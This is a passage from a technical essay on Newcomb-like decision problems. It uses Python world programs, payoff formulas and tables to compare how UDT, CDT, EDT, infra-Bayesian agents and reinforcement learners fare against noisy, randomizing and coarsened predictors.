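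Allowing for errors does not help, because a predictor facing this agent is always wrong, so it can't be right 90 percent of the time. If the agent has the best policy, either forecast would come true, so the predictor can't be wrong 10 percent of the time, and the accuracy requirement doesn't determine which forecast it makes. It could leave the box empty for every such agent and still have a perfect record.

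To forecast the act itself, the predictor must run S on the input that the agent will receive, but that input depends on the forecast. A programmer could have the predictor try both forecasts and keep one that comes true. This search finds two such forecasts for the first policy in the table, one each for the second and third, and none for the fourth.

*Mechanised Causal Graphs* mentions the solution of stipulating that agents never follow the policies that cause trouble, but its preferred solution is to make the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule. The call S("full") does this, so a and b can again take any values.

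### Responses to an impossible observation

Without the reversal, the predictor leaves the box empty if S("full") is two-boxing, and the agent receives the input "empty". An agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full box therefore never sees one, but what it would have done still costs it $999,000.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (Chris_Leong, 2018) uses Parfit's Hitchhiker as its example. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and takes them to town only if she predicts that they will pay her once they are there. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as another form of the transparent problem, and the payoffs support this. If rescue is worth M and the fare is K, paying is again the better policy when α is above M/(2M − K). A difficulty arises if the driver is never wrong and we ask whether an agent who never pays in town is rational. The driver never takes such an agent to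 town, so assuming that the agent is there leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows.

Chris_Leong proposes asking how the agent would respond to an input that represents an impossible situation, since on this view it is meaningless to ask what the agent would do in the situation itself. Chris_Leong formalizes this by numbering each possible state of the world. The agent's observations determine a number, and its decision algorithm takes that number and returns an act. An algorithm that never pays still returns "don't pay" when given the number for being in town, even though no consistent world puts the agent there, so the driver can consult that answer.

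Chris_Leong notes in an update to the post that UDT already works in much the same way. The transparent program doesn't have to handle impossible observations separately, because S is a function from strings to outputs and "full" is a string. The program always runs S on "full" once to make the forecast, and runs it on "full" again only if the box is full.

If S receives "full", it cannot conclude that a full box exists, because the predictor's call supplies the same string before there is anything in the box. If the predictor is exact and the agent two-boxes on "full", that conclusion would be false every time. A comment on *A Short Note on UDT* points out that a UDT1.1 agent never has to reason from a contradictory input, because it chooses a whole policy and has no input to consider while choosing.

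### The limit of small errors

Any error that sometimes fills the box for a two-boxer makes the observation possible. In Chris_Leong's example, somebody draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. The driver gives everyone a lift if the number is 1 and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number drawn is 120, we can easily imagine that it was 1, in which case an agent who never pays would be in town. In the transparent problem, this predictor has a = 1 and b = 0.0001, and always two-boxing earns $1,100 on average. Agents who one-box on a full box would still never see an empty one, because the predictor's only error is to fill the box for two-boxers. The reversal in transparent_world() makes both observations possible for every agent.

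This suggests treating an exact predictor as the limit of predictors with smaller and smaller errors. Chris_Leong is wary of the idea because an agent may choose differently with a perfect predictor than with one that errs very rarely. Whether this difference matters depends on how the agent decides.

For UDT, a small chance of error breaks a tie between two policies but never reverses a preference. Each average payoff in the table is linear in α, so as α approaches 1 the four values approach $1,000,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, which are what the policies earn against an exact predictor. The first two policies differ only in their response to an empty box, and they tie at α = 1 because agents with these policies never see one. With any positive chance of a reversal, taking the $1,000 beside an empty box is strictly better.

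For EDT, the limit as the error rate goes to zero differs from the result with an exact predictor. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, EDT does not consider acts that have probability zero. If the predictor is exact, there is no chance that the box is full and the agent two-boxes. An EDT agent that knows this and sees a full box considers only one-boxing, and gets the million. If the predictor errs once in a billion times and the agent isn't already certain that it will one-box, two-boxing with a full box has a positive probability, and EDT prefers it. The predictor predicts this and leaves the box empty almost every time. The agent's average payoff is therefore about $1,000 for every tiny positive error rate, but $1,000,000 when the rate is zero.

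Infra-Bayesianism, which uses a worst-case rule, has a jump in the other direction. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory with Alex Appel, explains the difficulty in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The theory represents a predictor by letting it make any forecast and assigning an infinite reward to any outcome that proves a forecast wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case never counts on an infinite reward, so it acts as if the forecasts will be right.

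This method fails when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is exact. If the predictor expects the agent to two-box on seeing a full box, it leaves the box empty, and an agent that would have one-boxed never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. No infinite reward follows, so the hypothesis that the predictor expects two-boxing remains a possible worst case, in which the agent gets at most $1,000. One-boxing on a full box then seems to have no advantage. The problem violates a condition Kosoy calls pseudocausality, which requires that what happens must not depend on the agent's choices in an event of probability zero.

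If the box has some small probability ε of being full whatever the predictor expects, the agent has a chance to refute the false forecast. Even a small chance of an infinite reward has infinite value, so the false forecast is no longer the worst case, and the agent one-boxes on a full box. The technical post *belief functions and decision theory* finds that, for an agent that would one-box on a full box, the value of the false hypothesis is infinite at every positive ε but falls to the value of the small box's contents at zero. It also finds that taking the limit as ε goes to zero at different stages of the construction gives different sets of possible outcomes.

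Kosoy describes two ways to extend the theory to the exact case. The first allows infinitesimal probabilities, so that an event that never happens can still carry an infinite reward, but this greatly complicates the mathematics. The second makes the agent noisy. A biased coin sometimes reverses the act the agent intended, and in the agent's model of the world, the box is filled according to the reversed act. Kosoy calls both remedies a little hacky. She also considers accepting the restriction as a standard of fairness, under which a decision problem may not penalize an agent for what it would do in an event of probability zero.

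None of this is necessary at α = 0.9. The post proves that when the agent faces a single known environment that may depend on its policy, including one with a noisy predictor, the theory gives the same policy as UDT. The proof assumes the agent already has the correct hypothesis. Whether the agent could learn that hypothesis from experience is a separate question, which the post presents as more interesting.

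Even an exact predictor satisfies Kosoy's condition if it instead calls S("empty") and fills the box when the answer is one-boxing. An agent that one-boxes on an empty box would refute the forecast that left it empty, so that false forecast cannot be a worst case. In general, according to *belief functions and decision theory*, exact predictors cause trouble when an agent must make a good situation slightly worse to bring it about, but not when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it.

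When the predictor makes errors, the agent does best to two-box on a full box and one-box on an empty one, which earns α(M + K) on average, or $900,900 at α = 0.9. At that accuracy, the agent faces an empty box one time in ten, and it then refuses the $1,000 and leaves with nothing.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Dai's first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent sees the result of a coin toss instead of the contents of a box. The problem is known as counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Lightly modernized, Dai's program is:

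```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "give $100":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
```

Dai leaves it to the agent to look inside Omega_Predict and "try to figure out how accurate it is". Here is a version that is right nine times in ten:

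```
def Omega_Predict(S, x):
    gives = (S(x) == "give $100")    # exact call
    if random.random() < 0.1:
        gives = not gives            # reverse the forecast
    return "give $100" if gives else "refuse"
```

Let a be the probability that Omega_Predict returns "give $100" if the agent would pay, and b the probability that it does so if the agent would refuse. The average final balances are

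- paying: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a);
- refusing: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000b).

Paying is better when 10,000(a − b) is greater than 100, which means a − b must be above 0.01. Dai says only that paying must make a favorable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", which here is 0.01. With equal errors, a − b is 2α − 1, so α must be above 0.505. At α = 0.9, the agent ends up with $4,550 on average if it pays and $600 if it refuses, so UDT recommends paying.

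CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay, for the same reason that they recommend taking both transparent boxes. The agent has already seen that the coin landed heads, and in that case paying costs $100 and brings no benefit.

The margin depends only on the ratio of the payment to the prize. In Casper's (2020) *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Omega asks for $1 and offers $10, so α must be above 0.55. In Kosoy's version, the agent risks $100 for a million, and 0.50005 is enough. In all of these versions, the agent therefore only needs to establish that Omega's accuracy is above a fairly low threshold, without finding its exact value. This is easy when the code consists of an exact call and a random reversal, and may be very hard when it does not.

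A biased coin also changes the margin. If heads has probability h, the agent pays 100 with probability h to improve its chance of a prize that is on offer with probability 1 − h, so paying is the better policy when a − b is above 0.01 × h/(1 − h). For a predictor with α = 0.9, this holds when h is below about 0.988.

Counterfactual mugging does not involve an impossible observation, even if Omega_Predict makes an exact call, because the agent sees heads half the time whether or not it would pay. This is why *belief functions and decision theory* counts the problem as pseudocausal even with a perfect predictor, while transparent Newcomb is pseudocausal only if the predictor has some chance of error. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to refuse, the agent can prove the forecast wrong whenever the coin lands heads.

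However, the program calls Omega_Predict only on tails, and the agent gets the chance to pay only on heads, so no single run contains both a forecast and the act it is about. An observer could estimate α only by comparing different runs with the same agent, or by having Omega write down a forecast before every toss. The agent doesn't need to do either, because it can read the code.

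## Running the agent again with fresh randomness

In the programs so far, the predictor's run of S has never disagreed with the run it was meant to forecast, and every error has entered afterwards. If S makes random choices, two runs can disagree without anyone spoiling the forecast. Suppose S one-boxes with probability p. A program needs a source for its random numbers, so let S take one as input, a "seed" between 0 and 1, and one-box if the seed is below p. The predictor can run S on the seed that the agent will use, or on a new one:

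```
import random

def same_seed_world():
    seed = random.random()
    box2 = 1000000 if S(seed) == 1 else 0          # the predictor's run
    return box2 + (1000 if S(seed) == 2 else 0)    # the agent's run

def new_seed_world():
    box2 = 1000000 if S(random.random()) == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if S(random.random()) == 2 else 0)
```

With the same seed the call is exact, and the forecast is right for every value of p. With a new seed the two runs are like two tosses of the same biased coin. Both return one-boxing with probability p² and both return two-boxing with probability (1 − p)², so the predictor's accuracy is

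p² + (1 − p)².

The box is full with probability p, and the agent takes the thousand with probability 1 − p. The average payoff is therefore

pM + (1 − p)K.

As shown earlier, the average payoff is the same whether the two runs share their randomness or the second run gets a new seed, but only the new-seed program can pay $0 or $1,001,000.

| Probability p of one-boxing | Accuracy with a new seed | Average payoff |
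|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 0.947 | 90% | $947,266 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $500,500 |
| 0.053 | 90% | $53,734 |
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 |

UDT recommends p = 1, and the predictor never errs about an agent that follows this advice. The program new_seed_world() does not fix the error rate, because the predictor errs only when the agent chooses differently in its two runs.

Once p is fixed, the forecast is independent of the act, so the two rows with 90 percent accuracy do not describe a predictor with α = 0.9. The forecast is right with probability p when the agent one-boxes and 1 − p when it two-boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.9. A record covering many agents could still look like α = 0.9 to an outside observer. If half of all agents have p = 0.947 and the other half have p = 0.053, the forecast is right for 90 percent of those who one-box and 90 percent of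 those who two-box. But an agent who knows its own p can't apply these figures to itself.

Neal gives a similar example, in which half of the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and forecasts the likelier act for each is right about 80 percent of the people who one-box and 80 percent of those who two-box. But someone who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so they know the forecast is right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box. Neal suggests that for people who randomize, one might require only that the overall chance of a correct forecast not depend on what the person knows.

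### Slips that the agent cannot prevent

An agent that can choose p will set it to 1, so a lasting error rate needs randomness that the agent cannot remove. Suppose S settles on an act, but in every run it slips with probability s and does the opposite. The agent's run and the predictor's run slip independently, so they disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), the chance that exactly one of them slips. This is 10 percent when s is about 5.3 percent. When they disagree, either run is equally likely to be the one that slipped, so the error is due to the agent as much as to the predictor.

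Trying to one-box now gives p = 1 − s, and trying to two-box gives p = s. Trying to one-box therefore earns (1 − 2s)(M − K) more on average, which is positive for any s below one half. There is no threshold like the noise model's 0.5005, because an agent that slips while trying to one-box sometimes takes the thousand anyway, so slips reduce the expected loss of the thousand by the same factor as the expected gain of the million.

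A predictor can average out the slips in its own runs by running S many times and forecasting the majority result, but it can't predict whether the agent will slip in front of the boxes. If s is 10 percent and the number of runs is very large, the predictor always identifies what the agent is trying to do and is still wrong one time in ten.

| Source of the disagreement, one time in ten | Agent tries to one-box | Agent tries to two-box |
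|---|---|---|
| Reversal after an exact call | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Slips in 5.3% of runs, predictor runs S once | $947,266 | $53,734 |
| Slips in 10% of runs, predictor runs S very many times | $1,000,100 | $900 |

In the last row, the box is always full for an agent that tries to one-box, and one time in ten the agent also takes the thousand by accident. UDT recommends the same choice in every row, but if we know only that the predictor is right nine times in ten, the value of following that recommendation could be anywhere from $799,000 to $999,200.

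### Rules for agents that randomize

According to Neal, Nozick specified in an endnote to his original statement of the problem that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes. An agent with p strictly between 0 and 1 then earns (1 − p)K, which is less than $1,000, while an agent with p = 1 earns the full million. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to one that leaves the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms.

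The rule is also hard to implement. Running S a thousand times would almost never distinguish an agent with p = 0.999999 from one with p = 1, so the predictor would have to read the agent's code. And if accidental slips count as randomizing, an agent that slips once in a billion runs finds the box empty.

A gentler rule, mentioned earlier, fills the box with the same probability p that the person one-boxes. Aaronson uses it in his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* to argue that tossing a coin doesn't avoid the paradox, because the predictor only has to know the probabilities, not how the coin will land. The agent can't distinguish this rule from new_seed_world(), which fills the box with probability p by running S once with fresh randomness, without calculating p.

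*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the same distinction in games where one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. In "pure-strategy simulation", the simulator learns which action the other player's random draw will produce, as with a shared seed. In "mixed-strategy simulation", it learns only the probabilities. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random, the simulator wins every round with pure-strategy simulation but gains nothing from mixed-strategy simulation.

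Their main example shows that lending can fail when the simulator sees only probabilities. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. When simulation reveals the actual action, an equilibrium with some lending leaves both players better off than no lending. When it reveals only the probabilities, Bob can lower the robot's rate of cooperation to about 83 percent, where Alice only breaks even on the loan. She then has no profit to cover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend.

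Bob gains by slightly lowering the probability because Alice's response is all or nothing. An agent facing Aaronson's predictor can't gain this way, because reducing p lowers the chance of a full box by the same amount.

### A majority of three simulations

Neal considers a predictor between these extremes. It runs three simulations of a person, each with its own random draws, and forecasts whatever the majority do. If the person one-boxes with probability p, the majority one-box with probability

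q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

because there are three ways for exactly two simulations to one-box and one way for all three to. The average payoff is Mq + K(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is 6Mp(1 − p) − K, and setting this to zero gives a maximum at

p = 1/2 + (1/2)√(1 − 4K/(6M)) ≈ 0.99983.

At this p, the box is full with probability 0.99999992, the forecast is right with probability 0.99983, and the average payoff is $1,000,000.08. Mixing pays about eight cents more than always one-boxing.

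The gain is tiny, but a single run gives none. Let ε = 1 − p be the chance of two-boxing. With one run, a small ε earns an extra Kε from the second box but loses Mε from the opaque one, which is a thousand times as much. With three runs and a majority vote, the opaque box is empty only if the agent two-boxes in at least two of them, which has a probability of about 3ε². The agent still gains Kε but loses only about 3Mε², which is smaller than Kε when ε is small enough. The best ε is about K/(6M), or one in 6,000, and the gain is then about K²/(12M).

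With more runs, the agent can gain more by occasionally two-boxing. With five, the box is empty only if at least three runs two-box, and the best ε rises to about one in 172, for a gain of $3.87. As the number of runs grows, the majority rule approaches the earlier rule of filling the box once p reaches one half, and the best payoff rises towards the same $1,000,500.

This kind of predictor can also make the sort of errors discussed earlier. If it reverses the majority result one time in ten, the chance of a full box is 0.1 + 0.8q, the best p is about 0.99979, and mixing adds about ten cents to the $900,000 expected from always one-boxing. In practice, the advice is still to one-box.

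*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves that a predictor can produce a rule from a fixed number of independent runs if and only if the chance of a full box and the chance of an empty box can both be written as polynomials in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. For example, no fixed number of runs can produce the rule "fill the box with probability 4p(1 − p)". At p = 1/2 the rule requires a full box, but every run might return two-boxing. The predictor would then see the same results as it would from an agent that always two-boxes, for whom the rule requires an empty box. Sampling can approximate any continuous rule as closely as one likes, but not a rule with a jump, such as Nozick's.

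### Real or simulated

Simulation also means that the agent may not know which run it is. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. A person could base the choice on any memory or passing thought, such as the number of letters in the name of a summer camp, so a reliable predictor would have to reproduce them all. The person deliberating would then be unable to know whether they are the original or the copy. One commenter objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain.

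Neal turns the idea into a calculation for a single, slightly unreliable simulation. The person gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation and in either case wants the real person to get the money. Someone who would not care about the real person if they were the simulation would decide as though they were certainly real, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing.

CDT considers what this one choice causes. If the person is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. If they are the simulation, one-boxing puts a million dollars in the box. Neither amount depends on what the other version of the person does, so the expected advantage of one-boxing is

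½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

whatever the accuracy R.

EDT also treats the choice as evidence about the other version, who makes the same choice with probability R. If both versions one-box, the payoff is $1,000,000, and if both two-box, it is $1,000. If their choices differ, the payoff is $0 or $1,001,000 with equal probability, because the person doesn't know which version they are. The average payoff in that case is the same whichever choice the person makes, so it cancels out. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice CDT's figure, because EDT also includes the gain from the other version's matching choice.

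Neal mentions in a footnote that the simulation might instead be highly accurate and that a careless assistant might then misfill the boxes. This is the noise model again, with an exact call and an error after it, but now the agent is unsure which call it is. Suppose the box matches the simulated choice with probability α. If the person is the simulation, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 1 − α to α, which is worth (2α − 1)M. If they are real, it costs K as before. CDT's expected advantage for one-boxing is

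½(2α − 1)M − ½K,

which is positive only if α is above 0.5005. For EDT, the other version is now certain to make the same choice, so the advantage is (2α − 1)M − K, with the same threshold.

| Place of the error | Accuracy | CDT's advantage for one-boxing | EDT's advantage for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation may choose differently | 0.9 | $499,500 | $899,100 |
| The simulation may choose differently | 0.5 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
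| The assistant may misfill the box | 0.9 | $399,500 | $799,000 |
| The assistant may misfill the box | 0.5 | −$500 | −$1,000 |

An unreliable simulation weakens the link between the simulated choice and the real one, but an agent who is the simulation still controls the box completely. CDT's figure depends on that control and not on the link, so it doesn't change. A careless assistant leaves the link intact but weakens the simulated choice's control over the box, so CDT's figure does change.

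The careless assistant seems the more natural explanation for a predictor with 90 percent accuracy. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation so good that people can't tell whether they are in it, but whose predictions are right only 70 percent of the time. The same doubt applies, less strongly, at 90 percent.

### How likely is it that this is the simulation?

The probability of 1/2 is natural when the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, but less obvious when it only sometimes runs one. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, which makes it 75 percent accurate. The agent chooses twice if the predictor simulates it and once otherwise. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice, depending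 on a coin toss, and can't tell the awakenings apart.

"Halfers" keep the probability of each coin result at 1/2 and divide it among the choosers in that case, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" count the expected number of choosers of each kind and get 1/3. The two methods can lead CDT to different decisions. If the predictor simulates with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise guesses, a thirder one-boxes when (2α − 1)M is greater than K, which is the same condition as UDT's. A halfer needs an accuracy of about 0.501 to one-box, while a thirder needs 0.5005. Both one-box at α = 0.9, which is far above either threshold.

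The agreement with thirding is not a coincidence. The paper proves that if a predictor's behavior can come from independent runs of the agent, the policy with the best expected payoff is always one that a thirder who follows CDT can stick with. But such an agent may also be able to stick with worse policies. With Neal's three simulations, the chance of being real is 1/4, and a simulated choice matters only if the other two are split. The advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is then

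¾ × 2p(1 − p)M − ¼K.

This is zero at Neal's best p, and a small move away from that p in either direction gives the agent a reason to move back. It is −$250 at both p = 1 and p = 0, because a single choice can't change the majority when all the others choose the same way. An agent that expects every version of itself to two-box therefore has no reason to one-box, and earns $1,000. An agent using UDT compares the payoffs of whole policies and chooses p ≈ 0.99983 without needing to know which run it is.

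The simulation approach has other limits. A predictor with the agent's source code might calculate p directly instead of sampling, and the paper finds no satisfactory way to treat that calculation as a run the agent might be in. It also proves that if a predictor's rule has jumps, no reasonable assignment of these probabilities can guarantee that CDT will accept the best policy.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

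*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* adds predictors of this kind to the Markov decision process, the standard model for learning agents. In a Markov decision process, the agent's state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities can also depend on the agent's policy, so the same action in the same state can have different results for agents with different policies. The paper's practical example is a self-driving car that other drivers know to be timid. They cut it off more often, even when it happens to drive aggressively.

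The paper's version of Newcomb's problem has one state and is the same as new_seed_world() but with smaller prizes. The opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, and the second box holds 5. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Averaged over both actions, the policy earns 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1.

According to a footnote, the more common version, in which the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, is an ordinary Markov decision process if the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The distinction between the same seed and a new one therefore matters a great deal to an agent that learns from experience. A value-based learner, which favors the actions with the highest estimated rewards, learns to one-box against a predictor that forecasts the act with α = 0.9, because one-boxing brings more on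 average.

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every stage against a predictor that responds to the policy, so the learner two-boxes more and more often and finds the box full less often. It ends up earning 5 when it could have earned 10.

The condition described earlier, that every action the learner takes must be optimal given its policy, applies to learners that keep exploring. The paper calls policies that meet this condition strongly ratifiable, and here always two-boxing is the only such policy. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, so a learner that stopped exploring early enough could keep one-boxing.

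The paper proves that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change continuously with the policy, but the learner may still fail to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a person tries to avoid Death by choosing between two cities, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the person will be. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on any policy. For learners that mix more smoothly, the paper constructs a problem with three actions in which even mixing is the only policy they could converge to, and proves that they almost surely never converge.

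A learner that never settles on a policy might still take each action a stable fraction of the time. For learners that come to favor the action with the highest estimate, the paper proves that if these fractions stabilize, all actions taken a positive fraction of the time must be equally good when an agent always takes them. This rules out a stable mixture in Newcomb's problem, since always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. Stable fractions are not guaranteed, however. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss counting ten times as much as a win, the learner swung between actions in longer and longer cycles. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that it never stabilizes.

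The paper suggests learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions as one remedy. Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that evaluates whole policies, and they report that it also behaves optimally in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, including a version with unequal payoffs. Some of these problems require a mixed policy. However, their agent knows the whole problem from the start, so it never has to learn how the predictor responds to its policy.

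## Running a simplified version of the agent

A predictor may be unable to run all of S on everything the agent will perceive, because it only has room for a smaller program or doesn't know what the agent will see at the boxes. In a "coarsened call", the predictor discards part of the input before running S, or runs a smaller program that only partly matches S.

Dai gives two examples of such programs in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One always returns the first bit of S's output, and the other returns the same output as S on some inputs. Neither is equivalent to S, but the choice of output for S has logical consequences for both.

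Suppose the agent outputs a long string. The first bit determines how many boxes it takes, and the rest determine what it says while taking them. A predictor that runs Dai's first-bit program can't forecast the speech, but it always forecasts the choice correctly, so it does as well as an exact call to the agent. If the first bit instead determined which hand the agent uses, the predictor would fill the box for agents who use a certain hand. An agent that knew this would use that hand and take both boxes.

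### Ten inputs and one call

Discarding part of the input has less obvious effects. Suppose the agent sees a number from 0 to 9 on the wall before it chooses. All ten numbers are equally likely, and the number has no bearing on the payoffs. The predictor doesn't know which number will come up, so it always uses 0:

```
import random

def coarse_world():
    x = random.randrange(10)               # the number on the wall
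    box2 = 1000000 if S(0) == 1 else 0     # the predictor ignores x
    return box2 + (1000 if S(x) == 2 else 0)
```

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. The table lists six of them.

| Policy | Average payoff | Forecast matches the act |
|---|---|---|
| One-box on 0, two-box on 1–9 | $1,000,900 | 10% |
| One-box on 0–8, two-box on 9 | $1,000,100 | 90% |
| One-box on every number | $1,000,000 | 100% |
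| Two-box on every number | $1,000 | 100% |
| Two-box on 0–8, one-box on 9 | $900 | 90% |
| Two-box on 0, one-box on 1–9 | $100 | 10% |

Only S(0) affects the opaque box, so the agent should one-box on 0. On the other nine numbers, taking the second box just adds $1,000. Under the best policy, the agent therefore always gets the million and gets the extra $1,000 nine times in ten. The predictor always predicts one-boxing, so it is right only when the number is 0.

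The predictor's code is the same in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 10 to 100 percent. Its accuracy is (1 + m)/10, where m is the number of other inputs on which the agent does the same as on 0. Of the 1,024 policies, the predictor is always right about two and right 90 percent of the time about 18, and its average accuracy across all of them is 55 percent. Accuracy therefore depends on both the predictor and the agent. Chris_Leong's objection that real predictors don't succeed equally with all algorithms applies here even to different policies for the same agent.

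The two rows with 90 percent don't describe a predictor with α = 0.9 either. If an agent one-boxes on 0–8 and two-boxes on 9, the forecast is right whenever it one-boxes and wrong whenever it two-boxes. The agent can see the number, so it knows whether the forecast will be right. Neal allows a person's knowledge to change the chance of a correct forecast by a small amount, so that realistic predictors can qualify. In this example, the chance is either 1 or 0, depending on the number the agent sees.

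### Can a coarsened call be 90 percent accurate for every policy?

If an agent one-boxes on five of the numbers and two-boxes on the other five, a predictor that doesn't know the number will be right half the time, whatever it forecasts. Reading the agent's entire policy, running S repeatedly or adding random errors won't change this, because the predictor still won't know the number. The same argument works for any detail that the agent can see and the predictor can't, if the detail is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

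Randomly reversing the prediction after the call to S(0) gives α = 0.9 for agents that ignore the number, but the best policy is still to one-box only on 0. That policy now earns $900,900 on average, and the predictor is right about it 18 percent of the time.

In Dai's second example, the predictor sees the number but can't handle every case. Suppose it runs a smaller program that matches S on 0–8 and always returns "two-box" on 9. The best policy one-boxes on 0–8 and two-boxes on 9. It earns $900,100 on average, and the predictor is always right. If the smaller program returns "one-box" on 9 instead, the same policy is still best, but it earns $1,000,100 on average and the predictor is right nine times in ten.

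The smaller program could also return the opposite of S on 9. The predictor is then right nine times in ten about all 1,024 policies, which is the closest a coarsened call comes to passing the test. But an agent that sees a 9 knows the forecast is wrong. As with the foreseeable reversals described earlier, its best policy is to two-box only on a 9, and α is no longer 0.9. For α to be 0.9 for every policy, the predictor must take account of everything the agent sees, and its errors must come from something the agent can't foresee.

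### A number drawn at random

The predictor could draw its own number by calling S(random.randrange(10)) instead of always using 0. This is the new-seed program again, with the number as the seed, so one-boxing on every number is best. Each number on which the agent two-boxes raises its average payoff from the second box by $100 and lowers its average payoff from the opaque box by $100,000.

More generally, let qₓ be the probability that the agent sees the number x, and let wₓ be the probability that the predictor calls S on x. Two-boxing on x gains qₓK and loses wₓM, so the agent should one-box on x when

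wₓ/qₓ > K/M.

With the standard amounts, the ratio has to exceed 0.001. Suppose the predictor calls S(0) 99 percent of the time and draws a number at random otherwise. For each number other than 0, wₓ is 0.001 and qₓ is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.01 and the agent should one-box on every number. The result would be the same if the predictor drew at random slightly more than once in a thousand games.

If the predictor always uses the same number but the agent has no idea which, a UDT agent has ten world programs on its list, one for each number, and gives them equal weight. The calculation is then the same as for a number drawn at random. To justify two-boxing on 7, the agent would have to give the program that calls S(7) a weight below one in 10,000.

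*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of how an agent's control over approximate models of itself works, and suggests that this control "should drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases". In programs that make a single call, the agent's output on x controls the box with probability wₓ, so its control falls in proportion to wₓ. But no single number measures how closely the predictor's model matches the agent, because the output on 0 can have complete control over the box while the output on 7 has none.

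### A majority over all ten inputs

Now suppose the predictor has time to run S on all ten numbers, and fills the box if S one-boxes on at least six of them:

```
votes = sum(S(i) == 1 for i in range(10))
box2 = 1000000 if votes >= 6 else 0
```

The best policy is to one-box on exactly six of the ten numbers. The box is then always full, and the agent also gets the extra $1,000 four times in ten, for an average of $1,000,400. The predictor is right 60 percent of the time. One-boxing on a seventh number would cost the agent $100 on average, and one-boxing on only five would reduce its average to $500.

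There are 210 ways to choose the six numbers. This is a problem for UDT1 because it chooses an output only for the input it has received. If that input is 3, the better output depends on what S returns for the other nine numbers.

| Other numbers on which S one-boxes | Better output on 3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Two-box | The box is empty either way |
| 5 | One-box | This output decides whether the box is full |
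| 6 to 9 | Two-box | The box is full either way |

UDT1 uses its mathematical intuition to predict what S does on the other nine numbers. If the intuition treats all ten outputs as linked, because they come from the same reasoning, then one-boxing on 3 implies one-boxing on every number. The agent one-boxes on all ten and earns $1,000,000, which is $400 less than the best possible result. If the intuition instead treats the outputs as unconnected and predicts that S two-boxes on the other nine, the agent two-boxes on 3, and by the same reasoning on every other number, and earns $1,000. Its prediction about the other outputs turns out to be correct, so the agent has no sign that anything went wrong.

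One-boxing on exactly six numbers is also self-consistent. If the agent expects to one-box on 0–5 and two-box on 6–9, each of those outputs is the best one given the rest. A UDT1 agent with the right expectations would therefore succeed, but UDT1 has no step that selects one of the 210 good policies over the others, or over two-boxing everywhere. Randomizing helps very little. If the agent treats all ten numbers alike and every run of S gets fresh randomness, the agent's best option is to two-box about 3.1 percent of the time, which adds only about $25.

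UDT1.1 compares all 1,024 policies, finds the 210 that tie for first place, and picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in a numbered list. S runs eleven times in this world, ten times for the predictor and once for the agent. Every run picks the same policy, as the two copies do in Dai's example.

The LessWrong post *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a stranger disagreement between choosing an output and choosing a policy. Omega draws a program at random from an enormous finite set, runs it, and fills the box if the program one-boxes. The agent is also a program from this set. The programs are numbered, and the agent sees its own number and the number of the program Omega drew. Omega always runs the drawn program as if the two numbers were equal.

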